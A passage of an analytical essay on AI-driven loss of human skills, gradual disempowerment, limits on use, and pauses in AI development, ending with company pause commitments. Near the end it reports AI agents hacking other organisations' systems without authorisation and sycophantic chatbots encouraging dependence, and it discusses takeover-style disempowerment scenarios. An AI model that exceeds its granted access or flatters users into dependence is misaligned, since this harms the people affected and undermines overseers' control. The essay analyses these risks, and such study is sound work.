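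The two groups of patients may have differed. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study nearly doubled. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had been referred, so they could not adjust fully for differences between the groups. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said there were several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone.

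The results on days with AI give another reason for doubt. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. Added to the original 28.4%, that would give about 36%, but the Polish doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients when using AI. Detection fell both with and without AI, as it would have if the later patients simply had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that the earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had also become worse without it. The Polish data are not enough to show which explanation is right, and both could be partly true.

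Even if AI caused the whole fall, doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like within three months. Budzyń and colleagues suppose that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they had to decide without AI. In an earlier experiment, doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when AI was also looking for growths. The cause makes no difference to a patient whose adenoma was missed, but a hospital could probably restore a doctor's attention sooner than a lost skill. Nobody has yet tested this by withdrawing the program and following the same doctors for a year. The researchers call for prospective trials, including trials in which doctors alternate between working with and without AI.

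### Brain recordings and surveys

In 2025, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab released *Cognitive Debt*, a widely discussed study of essay writing. Over four months, 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool while scalp sensors recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT users had weaker connections between brain regions in the frequencies associated with focused attention. They also felt that the essays were less their own and could not accurately recall what they had written.

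Weaker connectivity during a task may show only that people used an ability less, not that they lost it. The more worrying finding is that when some of the ChatGPT users later wrote without it, their brains still seemed less engaged than one would expect. But the sample was small even before people switched, and *Cognitive Debt* warns that selection effects may have influenced the result. Work Shift reports the study as showing that heavy reliance on AI contributes to "cognitive atrophy", which goes well beyond what a recording of people writing essays can establish.

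In a 2025 survey, researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University asked 319 knowledge workers about nearly 1,000 tasks they had done with AI. The more the workers trusted the AI, the less critical thinking they reported. They also said their effort had shifted from solving problems to gathering and combining the AI's answers. Hank Lee, a Carnegie Mellon doctoral student who worked on the survey, told Communications of the ACM only that it was "plausible" that high confidence in AI leads people to perceive less effort.

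The survey recorded people's own estimates of how hard they were thinking and did not test how well they could think. Workers may also be right to check a reliable tool less often than an unreliable one. The result is therefore worrying mainly where people trust the AI more than its reliability justifies, and self-reports cannot show where that happens.

Michael Gerlich of SBS Swiss Business School collected critical thinking scores from 666 people. *Cognitive Debt* reports a correlation of −0.75 between critical thinking and cognitive offloading, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. That is very strong for a study of this kind. But Gerlich questioned everyone only once, so people who dislike hard thinking may be more likely to turn to AI. The youngest participants also relied on AI the most and scored lowest, and age could affect both.

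### Trials in which people learned more with AI

Gregory Kestin and colleagues reported the most striking favourable result in 2025, from a physics course at Harvard. Each of 194 students studied one topic in a class built around group exercises and another at home with an AI tutor. Judging by tests taken soon afterwards, they learned about twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. The result is more impressive because the tutor was compared with good teaching rather than with a textbook alone.

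Kestin's team had instructed the AI tutor to take students through a problem one step at a time, and had given it worked solutions so that it would not make things up. GPT Tutor in Turkey had both features too, but it produced no gain in the exam. Part of the difference may be that Harvard undergraduates are unusually good at learning by themselves. The trials also tested different uses of AI, since Kestin compared two ways of learning new material, whereas the Turkish pupils had already been taught the topic and used AI only to practise.

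Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly gave 274 people ChatGPT's hints, a human tutor's hints or no help with algebra and statistics problems. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without help, and its gains did not differ significantly from those of the group with human hints. "Equivalent" in the title is a little strong, because the trial split participants across three conditions and four subjects, with only about 23 people in each combination, and could easily have missed a moderate difference.

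In another randomised trial, high school pupils scored 0.15 standard deviations higher with a tutor based on GPT-4o that chose problems to suit each of them, according to gentic.news' *GPT-4o Tutor Boosts High School Test Scores by 0.15 Standard Deviations*. This modest gain would move an average pupil past about 6% of her peers, and is worth having if the tutor is cheap.

These tutors all leave some of the work to the student. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes an AI mentor for disadvantaged students that may discuss strategy but may not supply answers, and finds that it can help them manage their own learning. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) reviews the classroom evidence and concludes that general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT can harm critical thinking when teachers don't structure their use. Microsoft sells such tools, so it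 had no commercial reason to say this. But a student who wants the answer can usually close the tutor and open an ordinary chatbot. In Turkey, a teacher and a member of staff sat in every session to prevent this, and few families could do the same every evening.

Whether more capable models do more harm matters for the argument about slowing down, but the evidence is thin. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), found no significant difference between studies that used different versions of ChatGPT, perhaps because coursework rarely needed the newer version's abilities. The trials with fractions also suggest that the version matters little, since any recent model can solve fraction problems. GPT-4 was wrong about half the time in Turkey and GPT-5 was given every solution, yet people learned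 less from practice with either. Still, no trial has given an older model to some students and a newer one to similar students, then compared what they can do afterwards. The newer model might do more damage because it can complete assignments that the older one could not, such as a long research project.

### Effects on other capacities and over years

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) concludes that early evidence suggests reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias. That caution fits the trials, which give fairly good evidence that people who let AI do their practice learn less, and weaker evidence that experts' existing skills decline when they use AI. Nobody has shown that AI has reduced a population's general ability to reason, and this would be hard to show because the pandemic and changes in schools and phones came in the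 same years.

The trials above tested skills that an examiner can mark, such as fractions, reading questions and debugging. None asked anyone to make a moral decision, so Vallor's claim about moral deskilling has not been tested directly. The nearest evidence comes from Myra Cheng and colleagues, who found in 2025 that people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became less willing to make amends. The study measured intentions after a brief conversation, and people may behave better or worse than they intend.

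Bengio and colleagues note that AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, and that a small share of these users show signs of greater loneliness and less social contact. But lonely people may be more likely to download a companion app in the first place. On creativity, Work Shift cites a finding that workers using AI produce a less varied set of results for the same task. This finding covers only their work with the tool, and they might be as inventive as ever without it.

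The trials were also too short to show what happens to a person who uses AI throughout school and the first years of a job. The Turkish trial had four sessions in one term, and participants in the American trials had access to AI for minutes. A small loss of skill could fade as people learn to use the tools well, just as calculators became less of a worry once teachers had adjusted to them. It could also grow, because a pupil who doesn't master fractions will struggle with algebra and have more reason to ask a chatbot for the answer.

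Older technologies offer some evidence over longer periods, but it is mixed. *Cognitive Debt* cites research in which people who had used satellite navigation more over their lives had somewhat poorer spatial memory. The correlation was only about −0.2, so differences in use statistically accounted for about 4% of the variation in memory. When the researchers retested people later, the heavier users had declined more steeply, which makes it less likely that they had merely started with a poor sense of direction.

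After AI programs began to beat the best human Go players, the players' own moves became more original, and they explored lines of play that people had long neglected. The philosopher Andy Clark takes this as a sign that people can think better because of AI. But Go players have to compete without AI, so they study its moves to learn to win on their own. Few office workers or pupils have as strong a reason to learn from what AI does for them.

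## Whether human capacities are better protected by slower development or by limits on use

Go programs could keep improving without weakening the players' reason to practise. This matters for the fourth premise, that slower development would protect human capacities, because a society could also protect them by limiting where and how people use AI. The choice between slower development and limits on use depends on how much of the harm comes from the race between developers.

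### How the race could reach classrooms and offices

A company that fears losing customers won't hold back a finished model until schools are ready for it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, in the middle of the American school year, so many teachers encountered it in their pupils' homework before their schools had a policy on it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that societies need time to develop "cultural antibodies" to a new technology, as they slowly did with spam email and addictive social media. A profession that revises its training every five years will struggle to keep up with products that change several times a year.

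Competition may also affect how companies design their products. Maggie Jackson, who writes about attention, says in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Overcoming Complacency and the Lure of Convenience* that technology companies remove "friction" to increase engagement and profit. She cites research that found some popular 2025 models were 50% more sycophantic, or flattering, than people.

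*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of 1.5 million conversations, found that, among conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than usual. In one pattern, users spent 50 to 100 exchanges asking the chatbot what to say to a romantic partner, and appeared to send its messages word for word. Developers train models partly on people's ratings, so a company that simply follows those ratings may end up with a product that encourages dependence.

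A race makes companies more tempted to design for frequent use, because a company that holds back can lose users to one that doesn't. But a company with no rivals would also like its users to come back often, so slowing the development of new models would not remove that motive.

Cutting junior posts leads to the same result more slowly. Beginners usually learn by doing simple work that experienced people find dull, and AI can often do this work more cheaply. Bill Gates, quoted in News Anyway's *Gates AI Jobs Warning Goes Beyond White-Collar Work* (2026), worries that it is "hard to move up the ladder when there is no bottom step". A law firm that stops training juniors can still hire experienced lawyers from firms that do train them, but if every firm stops, there will eventually be no experienced lawyers to hire.

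People may also neglect a skill before AI can replace it, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". A medical student who expects software to read all scans in ten years has little reason to train as a radiologist, and a hospital that expects the same has little reason to train her. If both act on that expectation, the hospital will need the software whether or not it turns out to be good enough. Faster development directly encourages this neglect by shortening the time people expect a skill to remain valuable.

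### Why people delegate when they would rather not

Workers and students also hand tasks to AI because their own rivals do. Suppose Ruth and Omar are junior analysts competing for one promotion, and each can write reports unaided or have AI write them. As illustrative values, the promotion is worth 10 to each of them and the skill gained by writing unaided is worth 3. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of promotion. If only one uses AI, that person produces more and has a 90% chance. The first number in each cell is Ruth's payoff and the second is Omar's.

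| | Omar writes | Omar delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth writes | 8, 8 | 4, 9 |
| Ruth delegates | 9, 4 | 5, 5 |

If Omar writes his own reports, Ruth gets 9 by delegating hers to AI and 8 by writing them herself. If he delegates, she gets 5 by delegating and 4 by writing. Omar is in the same position, so both delegate and get 5 each, when they could have had 8 each by writing their own. This is a prisoner's dilemma between two users of AI, and it would exist even if a single company made all the models.

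Whether they delegate depends on how much the AI helps. Let p be the chance that someone who delegates wins the promotion over a rival who writes. If the rival writes, delegating brings 10p and writing brings 8. If the rival delegates, delegating brings 5 and writing brings 10(1 − p) + 3. In both cases, delegating is the better choice only if p is above 80%.

With p at 90%, halting AI development would change nothing for Ruth and Omar, because the model they already have is good enough. But suppose the job also involves interviewing clients, and delegating only the interviews would give a 70% chance with today's model and 90% with next year's. Stopping next year's model would then keep both of them doing their own interviews.

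Expectations about future AI also affect what people delegate now. If Ruth and Omar believe that AI will soon make interviewing skills nearly worthless, they might value those skills at 1 instead of 3. The threshold then falls from 80% to 60%, and they hand the interviews over to today's model. A halt in AI development that they expected to last could reverse this.

Their employer could also alter the result without changing the model. Suppose it bases part of the decision on a test taken without AI, so that if only one of them delegates, that person wins just 60% of the time. Against a rival who writes, writing then brings 8 and delegating brings 6. Against a rival who delegates, writing brings 7 and delegating brings 5. Both now write their own reports whatever the other does.

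The example leaves out the time that AI saves and the benefit to clients who get their reports sooner. If these gains are large enough, the firm may be right to want both analysts to delegate. The example also leaves out people who use AI because they are tired or bored and would do so even without a rival.

Firms are under similar pressure. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* imagines the owner of a hammer factory who has known his workers' families for years and does not want to dismiss anyone. Then a competitor buys robots that make hammers faster and more cheaply. Most customers want the cheapest hammer, so he has to replace his workers or close.

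### Gradual disempowerment through economy, culture and state

Kulveit and colleagues extend this reasoning from firms to whole societies. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without people's work. AI could end that dependence even if no AI system ever sought power or made a sudden leap in ability.

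About 60% of American output goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. People earn money by working and influence what firms produce by spending it. If AI did most work better and more cheaply, firms that kept human workers and managers would lose to firms that replaced them, and less money would reach workers. In the milder outcome, people would live comfortably on investments or state payments while AI systems made most economic decisions. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and people would struggle to afford necessities.

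Until now, culture has needed people to pass it on, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. This check weakens if AI systems write and spread more of what people read and watch. AI companions can also offer more patience and affection than most people get from each other. Kulveit and colleagues compare a milder outcome to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists do remarkable work with modern tools while their cultures have little influence on the states around them.

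Governments need citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and staff offices, and this gives citizens bargaining power. The need for educated workers gave governments a reason to build schools, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that taxed AI profits and policed its streets with machines would need its citizens much less. Citizens might still vote, but they would have less bargaining power.

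Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, draws the same comparison but wrongly claims that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Those two countries better illustrate the milder outcome, in which a state keeps its citizens fairly comfortable but gives them little say. Norway also earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, but it became one long before it found oil.

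Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three systems may not correct each other, because influence in one can be used to gain influence in another. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money to shape both laws and attitudes to smoking. Attempts to help can also shift the problem elsewhere. If a government pays an income to everyone who has lost a job to AI, it solves their money problem but gains power over them.

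Loss of skill makes all of this harder to reverse. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told CBS News that if people stop practising what AI systems do for them, nobody will be able to step in when something goes wrong. But people could also lose influence while keeping their skills. An excellent accountant whom no firm needs can still do the accounts, but would gain nothing by going on strike. Examinations and compulsory practice alone would therefore not prevent gradual disempowerment.

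Handing over decisions does not by itself disempower people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls disempowerment permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of getting it back. People who leave decisions to lawyers and fund managers, for instance, can still dismiss them.

### Objections to the scenario

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, gives the most detailed reply. It accepts that people may stop earning wages but argues that some will still own the companies, land and machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to these owners, and if AI systems do earn money, governments can tax it. The notes therefore consider it likelier that a few people become extremely powerful than that everyone loses power. If AI systems do what people want, the notes estimate that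 all humans losing power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Ownership may protect people less than this suggests. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which was very rich when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Even if the objection is right, most people would lose their influence. An owner who let AI make every investment decision would keep the income but get no practice in judgement.

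*Also very rough response*, a response on the forum LessWrong, suggests that part of the dispute is over what "aligned" means. Gradual disempowerment can still happen if aligned AI is AI that does roughly what its developer wants and approves of. The danger largely disappears if the term means AI that carries out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, but such AI is much harder to build.

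Another objection is that handing decisions to AI might not be bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent and a well-designed AI might decide better. This is serious for anyone who cares only about results, but it has less force for Vallor or Pope Leo, who think that people should exercise moral judgement themselves.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios show a society sliding towards disaster while hardly anyone resists. In his view, they include feedback that worsens the slide but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as protest movements and changes in public opinion. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of technology to an open door, which people can still decide not to walk through.

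Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and act together, but argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence the politics and culture through which people would have to act. This argument is weaker for the early stages, when workers can still strike and voters still matter. However, Jedlička argues that expecting much more advanced AI could severely disrupt society even before it arrives.

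*thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that a gradual danger leaves time to understand it and respond. This is true only if the change is slow enough. If AI went from helping most professionals to replacing them within four years, many voters would have only one national election to react. This argument against worrying about gradual disempowerment therefore also supports slower development.

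### Five years with today's models

If every model stayed at today's level for five years, people could still use the models, and companies could still cut their prices and build new products around them. This freeze is stricter than anything Amodei proposes, and it leaves out the problem of getting developers to comply, but it shows the most that slower development could achieve.

Use would almost certainly keep growing during the freeze on new models. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 figure of more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone, about a tenth of the world's population. Bengio and colleagues put the share of users in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America at probably below 10 percent. If that share grew to 50 percent during the freeze, those regions would have more than five times as many users.

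These figures understate how far use could still spread. Someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe a week counts as a user just as much as someone who has it write everything she sends. Wade observes that most companies use only a small part of what existing models can do. The harm to learning in the Turkish school came from GPT-4, a 2023 model, so more pupils could learn less even during five years without better models.

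A five-year freeze on new AI models would let schools and researchers study and adapt to models that stayed the same. A child who started secondary school at 13 would have the same models available until she finished at 18. Her teachers could spend the first year finding out which assignments pupils hand to a chatbot, replace those assignments in the second and check the results in the third. Researchers could follow the same doctors for five years and publish results that still described the software in use. Without a freeze, such a study would probably be out of date by the time it appeared.

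Jackson observes that people tend to adopt a technology unthinkingly in its first years and use it more deliberately later. If she is right, some of the harm would fade during the freeze even without new rules. But people also form habits in those years, and a pupil who does not learn to write an essay at 14 might not learn at 19.

| Harm | Likely effect of the freeze |
|---|---|
| Pupils hand homework to chatbots | Continues, but schools have time to change the work they set |
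| Users depend on flattering chatbots or companions | Continues, and may grow if companies compete for attention instead of capability |
| Firms cut junior posts that today's models can replace | Continues as more firms adopt the models |
| People stop practising tasks that only better models could do | Postponed |
| People neglect a skill because they expect AI to replace it | Reduced, if they believe the freeze will last |
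| AI replaces people in most work, and they lose influence | Largely postponed, since it depends on more capable AI |

A freeze would therefore do more to prevent future harms than to reduce those researchers have already measured. This supports a weaker version of the fourth premise. Slower development would protect some capacities directly, but it would only give schools and hospitals time to act on the ones that students and doctors may be losing now.

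Schools and other institutions might not use the time a freeze gave them. Many schools would put off changing how they set homework if they had no urgent reason to do it. If researchers kept working on new methods during the freeze, several years of progress might also arrive at once when it ended.

### Ways to limit use

A school or employer can act where the harm occurs, whatever the developers do. Jackson notes that universities are returning to oral and pen-and-paper exams. These give students a reason to practise, and better chatbots don't make them easier to pass as long as devices stay outside the room. Such exams work less well for a dissertation, which takes months. A university could question each student about it afterwards, but 20 minutes each for 150 students would take 50 hours of a teacher's time.

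The trials suggest that AI tutors that withhold answers avoid much of the harm to learning. Students can open an ordinary chatbot instead, so these tutors probably work best alongside an exam that makes copying pointless.

Aviation has dealt with a similar problem for decades, because autopilots do most of the flying on airliners. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed, because it was concerned that constant use of automation could make pilots slower to recover an aircraft in trouble.

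A 2014 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues suggests that mental skills need practice more than manual ones. The researchers tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying held up well even if they rarely practised it, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. If the same is true of doctors, they would benefit more from practising diagnosis without AI than from practising how to handle the instruments.

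Mitchell recommends "strategic friction", or points in a process where a person must stop and take part. Shafiabady, in *As AI becomes cognitive infrastructure, policy-makers must govern for resilience*, wants governments to encourage or require AI systems to state their assumptions, offer counter-arguments and prompt users to check important answers. Companies may fear that friction would drive customers away, but Jackson mentions a study in which new users preferred a meditation app with compulsory lessons to one that let them start at once. However, people who meditate want to practise, while someone who asks AI to draft an invoice wants to be finished and may click past every warning.

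China has limited one use of AI while its companies have gone on developing new models. Its rules on AI services that imitate human interaction took effect on 15 July 2026. A draft from December 2025 would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and would have barred them from designing services to replace social contact. Shortly before the rules took effect, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable human-like custom agents.

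It is too early to know whether people now spend more time with each other as a result. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that a state that protects its citizens from AI-driven culture gains more power over what they may say and hear. This is a particular concern in a country that already censors heavily.

### Gates's reserved jobs and the 40 percent

Gates made the broadest proposal in an essay of 26 August 2026, "The turbulent AI era is here. The choices we make now are critical" (cited in TechRepublic's *Bill Gates Says Some Jobs Should Be Off-Limits to AI*, 2026). He suggests that society make some work "Human Reserved", much as it sets aside land for nature reserves when it could have built there. His example of such work is telling a patient that she has an incurable disease. The Free Press Journal's *Bill Gates Calls For 'Human Reserved' Jobs* reports that he also recalls the people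 who cared for his father, who had Alzheimer's disease, and says that no robot could or should have done their work.

Gates offered 40 percent as an upper limit on the share of jobs to keep off-limits to AI, though Chebaro describes it as a proposal to set aside that share of occupations. According to Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026), Gates had been trying to work out how much employment such a policy could save. He could imagine reserving 40 percent of jobs at first, in "a very extreme form" of the idea, and added, "But that's as high as I can get."

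He told Axios that some jobs might belong to people forever, while others might have only temporary protection so that, for example, factory workers near the end of their careers would not have to start again. He also said he would not completely ban AI from education or health care, where protected workers could use it to do better work.

Reserving some jobs for people would protect some capacities better than others. If only people may look after small children, the children will still have a person to form a relationship with. But reserving teaching for people wouldn't ensure that teachers keep using their judgement. A teacher could let AI plan every lesson and mark every essay, and would slowly lose the ability to do either.

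Gates also wants to tax robots and AI tokens, the small pieces of text and other data that models process. Employers pay payroll tax on workers but can usually deduct the cost of a robot, so he argues that the current tax system favours machines. A token tax would discourage some delegation, but it would fall equally on a student who asks for a hint and one who asks for a finished essay. If it became a government's main source of income, it would create the dependence on AI revenue that Kulveit and colleagues fear. *Position* warns of the same danger and recommends that governments pass the tax while they still have a reason to look after their citizens.

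### Paternalism, lost benefits and evasion

The common objection that adults should decide for themselves which skills to keep is weak when others bear the loss. A rule that pilots must practise protects their passengers, and a similar rule for doctors would protect patients. Schools already make children learn things they would rather not learn.

The case against limiting use is much stronger for an adult who asks a chatbot how to answer her boyfriend. Sharma and colleagues say that relying on someone else's judgement is not disempowering in itself, and that users may have a lasting wish to defer to AI. In their view, losing a skill is disempowering only if a person needs it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by her own values. But some users in their study regretted sending messages that AI had written, and one comment was "it wasn't me". Such regret supports offering optional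 settings, such as one that asks users for their own draft first, but it is not enough to justify a ban.

Limits on use can also deprive people of benefits. In trials, AI raised the detection of adenomas by about 8 percentage points. If that figure is right, doctors who did every tenth colonoscopy without AI would miss adenomas in about 8 more patients out of every 1,000. To justify this, a hospital would have to believe that the practice prevents at least as many misses in the other colonoscopies, or when the software fails. With a still image, such as an X-ray, a doctor could get the practice by recording her own findings before she sees the program's, and the patient would lose only a little time.

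The harm a limit does also depends on who is subject to it. A university-wide ban on chatbots would have taken practice problems away from Simon, the blind student, who had no good substitute, but a rule that covered only the examination would have let him keep them.

The last objection is that people will evade any limit that loses them money or a competitive advantage. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps. They argue that the more value a limit sacrifices, the more companies gain by getting round it. If only some countries adopt strict limits, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence.

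The best argument for slowing development instead of limiting use is that it would be easier to enforce. A few dozen companies build the leading models, but no government can monitor the hundreds of millions of people who use them. A limit on developers also restricts people who would ignore a limit on use.

A government can enforce some limits without watching everyone. An invigilator can see whether a student has a phone, and a regulator can ask for a pilot's simulator record. Airlines compete fiercely on price, but none saves money by using unqualified pilots, because the same rule applies to all of them. However, there is no similar way to check who wrote an essay at home.

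Foreign competition is a problem for some of the jobs Gates would reserve for people, but not others. He told Axios that childcare and jury service are clearly better suited to people, and both happen locally, so a country could reserve them without losing business to other countries. If it reserved factory jobs, it would have to pay more for its goods, subsidise the factories or keep out cheaper imports. Chebaro's complaint that markets do not work this way therefore applies more to factory jobs than to childcare.

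Some limits would also be easier to maintain if AI developed more slowly. For example, the legal profession would have to reconsider a rule about which tasks trainee lawyers may leave to AI each time a new model could do more of their work. A ban on devices in an examination hall would not need this revision, because it does not depend on what the devices can do.

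## What slowing down means, and how far companies have done it alone

Newspapers use "pause" for anything from a two-week break in one kind of training to a worldwide ban on superintelligence. A person could reasonably support one and oppose the other.

### Five ways to slow down

Proposals for slowing AI differ in what they stop, for how long and on what condition.

- A pause stops a stated kind of development for a stated time.
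- A moratorium is a ban that lasts until a stated condition holds.
- Pacing limits how fast frontier capabilities grow without stopping the work.
- A capability cap forbids models above a set level, however long a developer took to get there, until somebody raises the cap.
- A release delay keeps a finished model from the public until the company considers it ready, while the company can go on using and improving it.

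Suppose a company finishes a new model every six months, each one step more capable than the last, and normally releases it at once. After two years, the measures would have these effects.

| Measure | Steps the company has taken | Steps the public can use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Six-month release delay | 4 | 3 |
| Six-month pause at the start | 3 | 3 |
| Pacing at half speed | 2 | 2 |
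| Cap at one step above today's model | 1 | 1 |
| Moratorium whose condition nobody meets | 0 | 0 |

The release delay and the pause look the same to the public. The pause puts the company only one step behind its old schedule, because it then resumes adding a step every six months. Under pacing, the company falls further behind that schedule every year.

People who write about slowing AI use these words inconsistently. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction, which could include a complete stop. Amodei, however, says that pacing does not mean halting training. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that developers stop certain work each time a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. Developers would resume when the work is safe enough, not on a fixed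 date, so this is closer to a moratorium. The international agreement that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose is also closer to a moratorium, because it would halt dangerous advances until development can go ahead without catastrophic risks. A moratorium may be short if the company that wants to resume is the one that judges whether the condition has been met.

A cap on AI capability requires a way to measure it. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, proposed limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), a company would have to show that it had dealt with the risks of each level before moving to the next. The first test would be whether people can see and understand what the model is doing.

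OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare. The measure might also miss some gains in capability, since many recent ones have come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer, which do not necessarily improve text prediction.

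### Four calls to slow down

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called for a government moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. It warned of propaganda and of losing control of civilisation, and also asked whether people should automate away all jobs, "including the fulfilling ones". The word "fulfilling" suggests that work can be worth keeping for the sake of the person who does it.

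The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which the same institute organised, called for a ban on developing superintelligence alone, until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and controllably and the public strongly supported building it. The risks it cited ranged from human extinction to economic obsolescence, disempowerment and the loss of dignity. The second condition would let people refuse a superintelligence that was safe but left them with nothing to do. However, the ban would not cover the chatbots that students already use.

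In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. The signatories wanted the option to exist but did not call for anyone to slow down yet. They feared that capabilities might soon grow faster than people could understand or control them. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Ilya Sutskever, the head of Safe Superintelligence, thought the plan could work only internationally and that a bad version could make matters worse.

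The joint statement doesn't mention human capacities in its request or its reasons, though a few personal comments come closer. Stephanie Chan of Google wrote that AI may progress far faster than societies can adapt, and Edward Hughes, chief scientist at Inherent, wanted time to understand society-wide changes.

Amodei had also signed the statement, and in his September essay he asked companies to start pacing. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. Since about that summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors, and groups of AI agents had begun attacking computer systems without being asked to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet. He proposed that companies first admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies then coordinate on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments finally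 seek agreement with authoritarian states.

The two calls that the Future of Life Institute organised mention the loss of meaningful work or human influence. The two from inside the industry are almost entirely about control and misuse, perhaps because employees write about the dangers they see at work. But a company that slowed down only because of those dangers would have no reason to stay slow once its models were controllable and secure against misuse, even if they were replacing every junior analyst.

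It is also unclear whether Amodei would want a pause if everyone took part. He rejects one partly because authoritarian states might build AI first, and partly because he values the benefits and thinks developers can build AI safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, replying to the second essay, wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that bound all the relevant parties. His answer would show whether his company is racing against its wishes. If he would still refuse, assurance about China could persuade him to slow down but not to stop.

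### Anthropic's promise to pause

Before any of the pauses of 2026, Anthropic had promised to stop if its safeguards fell behind. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. Anthropic would test each model for dangerous abilities, such as helping novices make biological weapons, and hold back a model that was too risky until it had adequate protections. Anthropic itself would decide when this moratorium applied.

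Anthropic had loosened the policy before. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time its models reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025, Obsolete found that the policy no longer included everything Anthropic had promised to work out in advance. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated and that the current one listed the capabilities that would require the fourth level. But the current version had dropped the detailed tests meant to give early warning of those capabilities.

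Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company had given up its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor described the purpose as avoiding a slowdown. No training stopped or started as a result. Anyone can compare the published versions of the policy, but Anthropic decides whether its lead is significant.

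Defenders of looser policies argue that because the field changes so quickly, a rigid promise can bind a company to measures that are no longer useful. That is reasonable for technical details, such as which test to run, but less convincing for a promise to stop, which is useful mainly when stopping would hurt the company. The new condition also seems likely to excuse the company most of the time, since Amodei himself says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

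He still promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that he does not explain why he expects the company to notice this in time, or to stop if it did.

### The pauses of August and September

In the months before these pauses, AI agents belonging to several companies had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems, mostly during tests.

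OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good outputs, for two weeks. The company said it wanted to strengthen its controls. The pause covered the training that prepares its latest models for release. According to the company's *Path to Astra*, its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI kept selling its existing products and began to release its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

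Anthropic followed within two weeks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks and was the second of the leading laboratories to disclose such a pause. Each company had its own incidents, so Anthropic's pause is weak evidence that the first company's pause set an example.

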